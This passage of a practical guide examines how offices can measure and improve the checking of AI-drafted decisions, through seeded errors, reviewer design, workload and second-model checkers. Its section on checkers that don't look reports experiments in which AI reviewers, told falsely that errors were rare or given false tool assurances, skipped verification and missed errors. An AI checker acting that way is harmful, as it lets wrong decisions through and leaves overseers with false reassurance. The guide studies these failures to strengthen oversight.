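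A seeded error counts as caught only if the reviewer's final decision is right, so rejecting the draft and then making a different wrong decision doesn't count. The coordinator should also record the reviewer's reason for each correction, because a reviewer who reached the right decision by luck may not do so next time.

Finally, the office has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who overturns every draft will catch every seeded error. The coordinator can add drafts that experts have confirmed to be right, just as Evans and colleagues included 50 cancer-free mammograms, and count how many the reviewers overturn. The office can later use the same seeded drafts to test an AI checker.

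### How many seeded errors are enough

A low seeding rate makes the test slow. This table shows the 95% confidence interval for *d* if reviewers catch 60% of the seeded errors, and how many drafts pass through the office in the meantime:

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% confidence interval for *d* | Drafts at one seeded error per hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 36% to 81% | 2,000 |
| 40 | 24 | 43% to 75% | 4,000 |
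| 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% | 10,000 |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% | 40,000 |

An agency with 10,000 claims a year would need a full year to place 100 seeded errors. With *q* at 4% and *f* at 50%, a catch rate between 50% and 70% would mean an escape rate between 1.0% and 0.6%. If the agency's limit is 0.85%, the agency still can't tell whether the system meets it.

These intervals assume that the results are independent, which they won't be if a few reviewers handle all the drafts. Suppose five reviewers see 20 seeded errors each, and the correlation between results from the same reviewer is 0.1. The 100 results are then equivalent to about 34 independent ones, by the formula for grouped cases, and the interval widens to roughly 44% to 76%. Showing the same seeded draft to several people causes a similar problem, because if one reviewer overlooks an error, the next is likely to overlook it too.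 The office gets more information from many different errors spread over many reviewers.

An office that has to decide within a few months can combine two tests. In a separate session, reviewers read drafts, a third of them wrong, to show quickly which kinds of error they miss. During a pilot, the coordinator places a smaller number of similar errors in ordinary work. If reviewers catch 80% in the session and 55% in the pilot, the office can roughly estimate how much to discount results from such sessions, though the pilot figure will be imprecise.

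### Why artificial errors may be easier to catch

Seeded errors can also help estimate how many real errors nobody found. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist, proposed this for software bugs in the early 1970s. Suppose the agency's reviewers correct 120 of the model's own errors in a year and catch 60% of the seeded ones. If the two kinds are equally easy to catch, the reviewers received about 200 wrong drafts and missed 80, which are the 80 wrong decisions that did not show up in the agency's records.

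If reviewers catch 60% of the seeded errors but only 30% of the model's own, about 400 wrong drafts reached them and they missed about 280. The estimate therefore depends on how closely the seeded errors resemble real ones, and there are good reasons to expect seeded errors to be easier to catch.

People can only plant errors they recognise as errors. If everyone in the agency misunderstands the rule on seasonal income, nobody will write a seeded draft that breaks it, and no reviewer will object when the model does. Test designers also prefer errors with a clear right answer. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their 34 altered scores because the experts' consensus was unclear or recognising the error took knowledge from outside the video. This made their scoring fairer, but an office's real work will still contain errors that take outside knowledge to recognise.

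Real errors are also concentrated in difficult cases. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians working alone were right in 73% of the cases the AI got right, but only 52% of those it got wrong. A coordinator who places errors in randomly chosen files will put most of them in easy cases, where reviewers know the answer anyway. Seeded errors should go into files like those the model got wrong.

The size of a planted error also affects whether reviewers catch it. In the teaching videos, the experts noticed 55% of the largest planted errors but only 29% of the smallest. Someone writing an error that is meant to be unmistakable will tend to make it large, so the test can overstate how often reviewers catch the model's own errors. It can also understate this rate if a coordinator enjoys setting traps and writes errors subtler than any the model makes.

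Reusing the model's own wrong drafts avoids most of these problems. The coordinator takes the closed cases in which the accuracy test found a wrong draft, disguises them, and sends them to reviewers who haven't seen them, leaving the model's text unchanged. An accuracy test may yield only a dozen such drafts, so the office will still need drafts with artificial errors, but it can report the two catch rates separately. If reviewers catch 70% of the artificial errors and 40% of the model's own, the lower figure is the better estimate of *d*. Even that may be too high, because these drafts contain only errors that the experts found.

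## Arranging human review so that more errors are caught

An office whose reviewers catch only 40% of wrong drafts can try to raise that figure by changing when reviewers see the draft, how the draft presents its reasons, how many people read it and how long they have. Most of these changes take time, and some also lead reviewers to overturn more correct drafts, so the office has to measure both effects.

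### Judging the case before reading the draft

An officer who sees "refuse" at the top of a draft may then search the file for grounds to refuse. Psychologists call this influence of a first opinion "anchoring". One remedy is cognitive forcing, which means arranging the work so that people must think before they can accept advice. For example, the software can hide the draft until the officer has recorded a decision.

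*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three designs of this kind in an experiment with 199 people. On average, people using these designs relied less on wrong advice than those who received only simple explanations. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

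Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer can also make people too attached to their own. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), radiologists who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask a colleague.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The AI-first group saw the AI's analysis from the start. The other group answered using ordinary resources, then saw the AI's analysis and a comparison of it with their own, and could revise their answers. This second group scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards, while the AI-first group scored 85%. The three-point gap between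 the orders could easily be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On final diagnoses and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI alone scored slightly higher than either group, so their result doesn't show that reviewers catch more errors when they see the draft first. When advice is usually better than the reader's own judgement, any arrangement that makes people follow it more closely will tend to raise the average score, but it could also lower the catch rate.

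Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, recommend separating correct overrides of AI advice from wrong ones. Suppose that 9,500 of an agency's 10,000 drafts are unflagged, and 200 of these are wrong. If judging first raises the catch rate from 60% to 75%, reviewers correct 30 more errors. But if it also raises the share of right drafts they wrongly overturn from 0.5% to 1%, they add about 47 errors, and the agency makes more wrong decisions overall. With errors this rare, raising the catch rate by ten percentage points reduces total errors only if the rate of wrong overrides rises by less than about 0.2 points.

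One danger is that reviewers ignore good advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study in which 101 American physicians did better with AI assistance than without it, but often left out valuable recommendations from the model. Including them would have made the combined answers better than either the physicians' or the AI's.

An office that has its officers judge first should therefore not adopt the first judgement by default. If the draft differs from the officer's judgement, the officer should check the point of difference in the file and pass the case to a colleague if still in doubt.

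The model should also work without seeing the officer's judgement. Everett and colleagues had told their model to analyse each case independently, but physicians in the second group pasted in their own answers along with the case. In 48% of a sample of those cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI went first. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 model configurations a clinician's reasoning that omitted the correct diagnosis. The models then included that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and GPT-4o did so 29.8 points less often. If an officer shares a mistaken view with the model, the model may repeat it and the officer may mistake this for independent confirmation.

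Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer adds little time if they have to study the whole case anyway. In Everett and colleagues' study, physicians took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. But a benefits officer who had to judge a 40-page file first would lose most of the time the AI's draft was supposed to save. The office could require a full first judgement only where an error would do serious harm. For other cases, officers could skim the main documents and list two or three points that any sound draft must address. The office would have to test whether this shorter version works.

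### Warning lights and what happens when they are wrong

An office can direct reviewers to the doubtful drafts instead of asking for more scrutiny of every draft. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026, reports a randomised trial of this approach. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI each evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

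Half the physicians also saw a notice giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light showing how confident three models were in that recommendation. According to the trial's registration, the models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

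Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval includes both a trivial benefit and a large one. The score covers all six cases, so it doesn't measure the share of errors caught, and the trial can't separate the effect of the notice from that of the light. The planted errors may have been easier for the rating models to detect than a model's own mistakes. One of the three raters was the model that had written the advice, and it might well rate its own mistakes as correct.

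A red light on a correct draft wastes time and may persuade the reviewer to overturn it, while a green light on a wrong draft gives the reviewer a reason to stop looking for errors. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes a mild form of this reassurance in radiology residents. When residents changed their confidence in a reading but not the reading itself after seeing an AI's output, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

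Suppose reviewers catch 60% of wrong drafts without lights. With lights, they catch 85% of the wrong drafts marked red but only 35% of those marked green. If the light turns red for 70% of the wrong drafts, reviewers catch 70% overall. If it turns red for only 40%, they catch 55%, and the office would do better without it. In this example, the light must turn red for more than half of the wrong drafts to help. If the office counts a red light as a flag, the catch rate *d* for unflagged errors has fallen from 60% to 35%, so the office can't combine the new flag rate with the old catch rate.

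Reviewers could learn to discount an unreliable light if they found out when it had misled them. *Learning to Trust* (2026), a study of how people adjust to misleading confidence scores, told participants the truth after every judgement, which few offices can do. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people without such feedback found an adviser that had always been wrong as persuasive as one that had always been right. Offices should therefore show reviewers examples of errors that carried a green light, once any test with seeded errors is over.

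### Drafts that are easy to check

Longer explanations are a poor substitute for making answers easier to check. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations made users more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that written reasoning increased reliance on wrong suggestions about tutoring, whereas highlighting the relevant passages made no notable difference.

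Explanations can help under the right conditions. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. So a designer should ask what a reviewer would have to do to discover that each step is wrong, and make that quick. In the toy shop's case, a checkable draft might look like this:

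| Step | Result | Evidence or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in November and December | $120,000 | Accounts, page 12 (link) |
| Estimated sales for the year | $720,000 | Assumes that the other ten months sell as well as these two |
| Money left after costs | $108,000 | Costs take 85% of sales; accounts, page 14 (link) |
| Loan repayments for the year | $45,000 | Application, page 3 (link) |
| Other debts | None found | Software searched pages 1 to 38 of 44 |
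| Recommendation | Lend | Changes to "refuse" if yearly sales are below $300,000 |

A loan officer may not think to ask about seasonal trade, but she is much more likely to object when she reads the assumption that toys sell as well in February as in December. The last row shows how much this assumption matters, because the shop can't afford the loan if last year's sales were $260,000. The row on debts lists the pages for her to read herself, including page 40, where the tax debt appears. Such a row is important because omissions are common. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, they accounted for more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors.

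Even in this format, a model that doesn't understand seasonal trade may not list the assumption. A bank can reduce this risk by requiring certain entries, such as the months of data behind every yearly estimate, and by having ordinary software record which pages the model searched. Links to real sources can make a bad inference more convincing, so they are not enough on their own.

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) shows that a checkable format can save reviewing time on a simpler task. A model compared the fields of 200 applications with the supporting documents. On average, 76% of its roughly 7,000 field checks needed no manual validation, because they were either correct or obviously wrong, such as a misplaced digit. Judging whether an applicant's plan is sensible would be harder to divide into fields.

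*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) examines a more radical design, in which the AI gives evidence for and against each possible conclusion without necessarily recommending one. If it recommends none, the officer has no answer to copy. But she still depends on the model to find the evidence, so the design does little to help her notice evidence the model has left out.

### When a second reader is worth the cost

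Breast screening is the best-known example of routine double review. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a discussion or a third reader settles disagreements. The second reading is worthwhile because it often takes only about a minute and can catch a cancer that the first radiologist missed.

Recent trials have tested whether fewer readings can give the same benefit. In Sweden's MASAI trial, with about 106,000 women, software gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women this way, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading, with 44% fewer readings. Cancers that appear between screenings indicate what the readers missed. Follow-up results published in 2026 showed 1.55 of these per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading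 group, so fewer readings didn't lead to more missed cancers.

PRAIM, a German study of more than 460,000 women, used software partly to check radiologists' judgements after they had made them. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software classified it as highly suspicious, the radiologist received a warning. These warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. But radiologists chose when to use the software, so PRAIM is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

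An office that uses a language model to draft benefit decisions can't assume it will do as well, because the model lacks two advantages that the screening software has. The software has one narrow task, and biopsies and later diagnoses eventually reveal many of its mistakes.

A second reader also catches fewer errors than the first, because the first has already caught most of the easy ones. Suppose half of the agency's 200 unflagged errors are obvious and half are subtle, and any reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. The first reader misses 80 errors, 70 of them subtle. An equally good second reader finds 30 of these 80, or 38%, compared with the 60% of all errors that either reader would catch alone. If the second reading takes 20 minutes for each of the 9,500 unflagged drafts, it takes 3,167 hours a year, or about 106 hours for each error found.

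A second reading is not worthwhile if a missed error causes a loss of ten hours, but it is if the loss is greater than 106 hours, as it might be when a family loses its home. The agency should therefore reserve second readings for cases where an error would do the most harm, or for kinds of cases where the first reader misses unusually many errors.

The second reader should not see the first one's verdict and should ideally start from the file instead of the draft. Otherwise both may follow the same wrong advice. In a 2000 experiment with a flight simulator, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made about as many automation errors as people working alone. Knowing that someone else will also check may make each reader less careful.

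### Calculating whether there is enough time

Reviewers need enough time to carry out any of these procedures. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that time pressure and heavy workloads make people rely more on automation. Offices often buy AI to relieve those pressures, but plan around the time they expect to save before they know how long a proper check takes.

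The calculation needs only a few figures. An agency with 10,000 claims a year and 250 working days handles 40 a day. Suppose the system flags two of these, and an officer needs 30 minutes to decide each one from the evidence. A real check of each of the other 38 takes 20 minutes. The daily work is

2 × 30 + 38 × 20 = 820 minutes, or 13.7 hours

If each officer spends six hours a day on files, after meetings and telephone calls, the agency needs 2.3 officers for this work. If it has only one, and she spends an hour on the flagged claims, she has just under eight minutes for each of the other drafts.

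Lijo's search curve roughly predicts that reviewers who catch 60% of errors in 20 minutes would catch about 30% in eight. The agency would then issue about 140 wrong decisions a year instead of 80, even with the same model and written procedure.

The agency should time reviewers in a pilot and measure their catch rate to get the 20-minute figure, rather than rely on the supplier, which has an interest in a low estimate. It should also plan for busy days. If 60 claims arrive on a Monday and the officers have to finish them by evening, they will read faster. An agency without enough staff can send fewer cases through the system, accept a backlog or hire people.

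Sometimes the calculation shows that the system isn't worth using. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University imagines an AI that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who needs 11 hours to verify them. In that case, he says, doing the work the old way would probably be cheaper.

### Authority and accountability

A reviewer with enough time may still approve a doubtful draft if refusing is difficult. If approval takes one click, while refusal requires a form and a supervisor's signature, officers with long queues will approve some drafts they doubt. Both choices should take about the same effort. Reviewers also need a way to stop a whole group of drafts when they notice a repeated error, such as the misreading of the rule on seasonal income.

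Incentives can undermine this authority. When the publisher Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to AI safety, 34% chose automation bias and 27% chose misaligned incentives. These are opinions, but the two risks are plausibly linked. American Banker quotes Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer as saying that people whose employer rewards speed will probably defer to the AI.

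In another flight-simulator experiment from 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors if they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. An office could therefore judge reviewers on a random sample of their decisions, counting refusals of good drafts as errors, instead of on the number they complete. This is fair only if reviewers have enough time and the power to refuse drafts. If an officer has eight minutes for a 20-minute check, the manager who set the workload should answer for the errors.

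### Signs that review has become a formality

The records of an office can suggest that reviewers are no longer really checking, but each sign has other explanations:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How an empty review can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve almost every draft | The drafts are almost all right | Reviewers make small changes to wording |
| They spend only seconds on each case | The cases are simple, or they read the file earlier | They leave the file open while doing something else |
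| They record no reasons | They checked carefully but nobody asked for reasons | They paste in the same sentence or copy the draft's reasons |

Near-total approval becomes more informative as the number of drafts grows. If 2% of unflagged drafts are wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of them and never overturns a right one will approve 98.8% of drafts. The chance that such a reviewer approves 100 drafts in a row is about 30%, so a run of that length is weak evidence. The chance of approving 500 in a row is only about 0.2%, so a run that long suggests that either the reviewer is missing more errors than the office assumed or the drafts contain fewer.

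Reviewers sometimes spend too little time on a case to have plausibly read it carefully. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. No one can read a medical file in that time, though someone who thinks the automatic rule is sound might argue that the doctors didn't need to. In the Chinese hospital trial, specialists spent only about 15 seconds on the chatbot's report, but they then examined the patient.

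Turning these signs into targets would make them useless, because reviewers required to spend five minutes per file will soon record five minutes however carefully they read it. It is better to look for patterns that are harder to fake, such as whether reviewers open the linked evidence and spend longer on complicated cases. If several signs suggest that a reviewer is not checking carefully, the office should place seeded errors in that reviewer's work.

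## Checking with other models, programs and proofs

Human review takes hours, and reviewers miss some errors even when they have enough time. Software can check every draft in seconds or minutes. Some of these checks are exact, meaning they give a dependable answer to a narrow question. A second language model can answer broader questions, but it also makes mistakes.

### Exact checks

The simplest exact check recomputes the figures in a draft. If the toy shop's draft gave $120,000 times six as $750,000, a few lines of code would catch the mistake. Other programs apply fixed rules to dates and amounts. A rule that no medical reading can predate the patient's birth would have caught the blood pressure reading dated 1902 for a veteran born in 1959.

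If a draft contains code or a spreadsheet formula, the office can run unit tests, which check its outputs for inputs with known answers. Passing shows only that the code or formula works on those inputs. Multiplying two months' sales by six gives the right annual figure for a bakery with steady trade, so a test on that bakery would pass. A test on a seasonal business would fail, but someone who has forgotten about seasons won't think to write one.

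Checking also depends on selecting the right statements. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes Skepthical, a system that looks for errors in scientific papers. One component turns numerical claims into code and runs the code. It identified 27 of the 36 numerical errors that Skepthical found in astrophysics papers. It missed the other nine because it had not selected the statements that contained them.

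Exact checks cannot detect many reasoning errors. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had a language model predict the output of small programs and checked 337 of its claims about the programs' structure. None was wrong, so software that verified such claims had nothing to correct. When the same model looked for security flaws in code, its statements about individual lines were almost always right, and its errors were omissions and poor judgements.

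### What a formal proof proves

A formal proof is written precisely enough for a program, such as the proof assistant Lean, to check every step. If the program accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, unless the program has a bug. A benefits agency could write its rules in formal logic, enter the facts of a claim, and have software prove that the decision follows from them. This would rule out some reasoning errors, such as reversing a condition or skipping an exception.

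However, the proof applies only to the formal version of the rule. Suppose the law entitles seasonal workers to support if their income falls below a limit in any three consecutive months, and the person who formalises it writes "any calendar quarter". A worker whose income was low from February to April could then be wrongly refused support, even though the proof was valid. In the blood-pressure claims, software built on the project leader's email would have confirmed decisions based on a single reading, and most of those decisions needed correction.

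Computer systems can have bugs even when experts have formally proved important parts of them correct. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three such systems. They traced the bugs to assumptions behind the proofs, including mistakes in the specifications.

An agency should therefore have an expert approve each formalised rule and test it on past cases with known answers, especially cases close to the limits. If the same model writes the drafts and formalises the rules, one misunderstanding can affect both. Formalising a rule in this way is worthwhile when the rule decides thousands of claims. It is much less useful when the rule depends on a word such as "reasonable", because somebody has to decide what the word means before any proof can begin.

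### How many errors do model reviewers find?

Using one model to check another is already common. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports a company survey in which 36% of British business leaders said they cross-check AI output with a different AI tool.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test how many of them general-purpose models and two commercial review tools would find. The models found nearly all the errors in his first set, so he made the set harder, partly by deleting important information.

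The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool, found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about whether the researchers had reported all their measures, both of which a careful reader would have asked about.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and the best systems tended to make the most comments. The eleven systems he lists made 3,641 comments on ten papers, including duplicates, so using all of them would mean reading about 364 comments per paper. Litvak also used a language model to determine which comments matched a planted error, and he checked only some of its results and some of the planted errors by hand.

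Zubeldia and colleagues also measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, then gave twelve systems both the altered and the original papers. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) planted 90 errors in AI papers to test a checker based on GPT-5. They also reviewed by hand 316 errors that it reported in published papers.

| Test | Planted errors | Share found by the best system | Share of that system's reports that were false |
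|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak, psychology | 100 | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 | 71% | 3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 | 81% | 13% |
| Bianchi and colleagues, AI (one system) | 90 | 60% | 17% |

The share of errors found depended greatly on the model and the instructions. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's share to 37% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. A shorter list of things to look for raised GPT-5.5's share to 69%, but the share of its reported errors that were false rose to 17%, from 3% with the detailed instructions. An office therefore has to test the exact combination of model and instructions it plans to use.

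Reports of mathematical errors were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of reports of general problems. Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module to judge the reports of mathematical errors, which may have favoured Skepthical. Models judged most of the other results, with a human check on only one paper.

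The low rates of false reports would not carry over to an office, because scientific papers contain many real errors. Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported at least one mistake in 99% of 2,500 published papers. In the agency from the earlier example, only 200 of 9,500 unflagged drafts are wrong. If a checker catches 70% of those and raises false alarms on 5% of the correct drafts, it produces 140 true alarms and 465 false ones. Over three-quarters of its alarms are false, and staff may soon stop taking them seriously.

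### Why two checkers are worth less than their rates suggest

Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they miss exactly the same errors, both miss 30%, and the second checker adds nothing. In general, if each misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* at 30%, a correlation of 0.25 gives 14%, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 20%.

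Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations between 0.2 and 0.54 among the reviewers they compared on astrophysics papers. Two of the best systems, Skepthical and the coding agent Claude Code, had a correlation of 0.27. Together with their separate results, this implies that neither system caught about 17% of the errors, compared with the 11% expected if they were independent. But the correlation between the two was close to zero on numerical and citation errors, so some pairs complement each other well.

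Litvak's results show that multiplying the miss rates of many checkers can greatly underestimate how often they all miss the same error. If his eleven systems had missed errors independently, the chance of at least one error escaping all of them would have been less than 2%, but seven errors did.

Some errors are harder to find than others, so even checkers that work entirely separately will tend to miss the same ones. This explains part of the overlap, as it does with two human readers.

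Software engineers learned this in the 1980s. They had hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write several versions of a program and combining their outputs by vote. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are trying this method again now that language models write programs cheaply.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple missile-defence system. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran them all on the same million random cases. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independence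 predicts.

A second program still helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed on 702 of the million cases, while the published counts imply that two programs picked at random failed together on about 13. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 0.4, so an engineer who multiplied the failure rates would have greatly overestimated how safe the pair was.

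Some of the shared faults were reasoning errors. The programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, all the shared faults affected programs from both universities, so separating the teams had not prevented them.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

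Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%. The vote did better than the average model (about 75%) but worse than the best one (90.5%). If the models' errors had been independent, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

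Faults in the questions explain some of the overlap. A few of the hardest questions depended on documents that the models did not have, and one offered an option that contradicted itself. But offices have similar problems. If a page is missing from a claimant's file, every model that reads the file may make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that models from the same developer are more likely to agree when both are wrong, but also that more accurate models have more correlated errors. An office that chooses the two most accurate models may therefore find that they make similar mistakes, even if they come from different companies. Manrique and colleagues report that similarity between models is associated with their ability, not their developer. But they also counted agreement on right answers, so the most accurate models were bound to look similar.

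Models that agree and are confident can still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were both highly confident in the wrong answers they shared, although the sample was small.

The overlap in errors varies widely between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares four pairs on graduate-level science questions. For one pair, both models gave the same wrong answer in 47% of the answer pairings where at least one model was wrong. For another pair, the share was 2%. An office therefore has to measure the overlap for the pair it intends to use.

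### When the checker doesn't look

A capable checker is no help if something persuades it to skip the check. Lijo tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed one-page briefs containing nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports. The model could look up any figure in the original report. Under its instructions, each look-up counted as three minutes of lost time and each missed error as ten hours.

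In this part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the model this, no errors remained after its review. When he told it that only 3% of the briefs were wrong, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 9 of the 40 briefs still contained a wrong figure. It looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews.

The model followed its instructions sensibly. At the stated costs, looking up all nine figures is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs are wrong, and the model had been told, incorrectly, that 3% were. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the error. The experiment used one model and a small number of briefs, and it provides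 no direct evidence of how people would behave.

Liu and Gao found a similar problem when models receive reports from another tool. They asked models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from an automatic code-analysis program. Some notes contained a false assurance that a safety check was present, and others contained a false alarm that one was missing. The share of flaws that models detected was up to 19 percentage points lower with false assurances than with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because they prompted models to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

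The models could often have detected that the assurances were false. One model disputed only 28% of the false assurances during an ordinary review. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim in a separate request, it refuted 76% of the individual false claims. Showing it the refuted claims before it reviewed the code raised its accuracy when given false assurances from 54% to 66%. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. Instructions in the review request to be more careful did not reliably help either model.

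A language model's draft often contains assurances such as "no other debts were found". A checker that reads the draft first may accept this without searching the source documents for other debts.

### Choosing and measuring a second checker

Running the same model again is a poor way to check its answer. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times each and found no additional errors, but pooling the results of different models raised the number of errors found from 71 to 91. Rewording the instructions may not be enough to stop two copies of a model from making the same mistakes. In later work on independently written programs, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent shared failures. An office should therefore use a checker from a different model family.

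The checker also needs its own access to the evidence. If it receives only the pages that the first model selected, it cannot discover what the first model left out. Access alone may not be enough. Claude Code could have fetched the papers cited in the astrophysics articles but never did, and it found at most 27% of the citation errors. Skepthical, which had to open the cited papers, found 47%. Skepthical had no advantage on machine-learning papers, probably because the models already knew that literature. No model knows an office's confidential files from training, so the software should require the checker to open them.

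At first, the checker should not be given the first model's conclusion, reasoning or claimed error rate. It can decide the case from the file, and ordinary software can compare the two conclusions. If they differ, an officer decides the case. Comparing conclusions can't reveal unsound reasoning behind a right answer, so the checker should then verify the draft's claims one at a time, in separate requests. To look for omissions, it can work through an expert-written list of what any sound draft must address.

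Reviewers should not treat agreement between the two models as proof. Both models can make the same mistake, and their agreement can then falsely reassure reviewers, just as the traffic lights could falsely reassure physicians.

Finally, the office should measure how many errors both checkers miss. It can give them the same 100 wrong drafts, preferably ones that the drafting model produced itself:

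| | Second checker catches the error | Second checker misses it |
|---|---|---|
| First checker catches the error | 58 | 12 |
| First checker misses it | 12 | 18 |

In this example, each checker catches 70 of the 100 errors, but the second catches only 12 (40%) of the 30 that the first misses. Together they miss 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 27%, so the office can reject the 9% expected if the checkers missed errors independently. The office should also run both checkers on correct drafts, because two checkers can raise nearly twice as many false alarms as one.

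A test of this size can't support claims about very rare failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no practical experiment can establish independence at the failure rates required of life-critical software. An office that needs an error rate of one in a million therefore can't show that it meets that rate by multiplying the error rates of several checkers.

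The same test should include the human reviewers, because they may overlook the same omissions as the models. If the checker's alarms count as flags, the office has to remeasure the catch rate *d* on the drafts that the checker passes.

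## Deciding whether the system is fit for use

Tests of the drafts, the flags, the reviewers and the checkers each produce a rate. The approver has to combine these rates, allow for the uncertainty in each, and choose between approval, refusal and something in between. For example, an invented benefits office decides 20,000 claims a year. Before testing began, its director set the maximum escape rate *e* at 1%, or 200 wrong decisions a year.

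### Multiplying the measured rates

Experts audit 600 randomly chosen drafts and find 30 wrong, so the draft error rate is 5%. The system flagged 12 of the 30. The other 18, or 3% of all drafts, would have reached the reviewers without a flag. In a separate test, the reviewers catch 62 of 100 seeded errors and miss 38. The best estimate of the escape rate is

*e* = 3% × 38% = 1.14%

or 228 wrong decisions a year.

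This is only slightly above the limit, and a manager who wants the system may argue that the tests were unlucky. They may just as well have been lucky. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged wrong drafts runs from 1.8% to 4.7%, and the interval for the share of errors that reviewers miss runs from 28% to 48%. Multiplying the two upper limits gives a cautious bound:

4.7% × 48% = 2.3%

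or about 450 wrong decisions a year.

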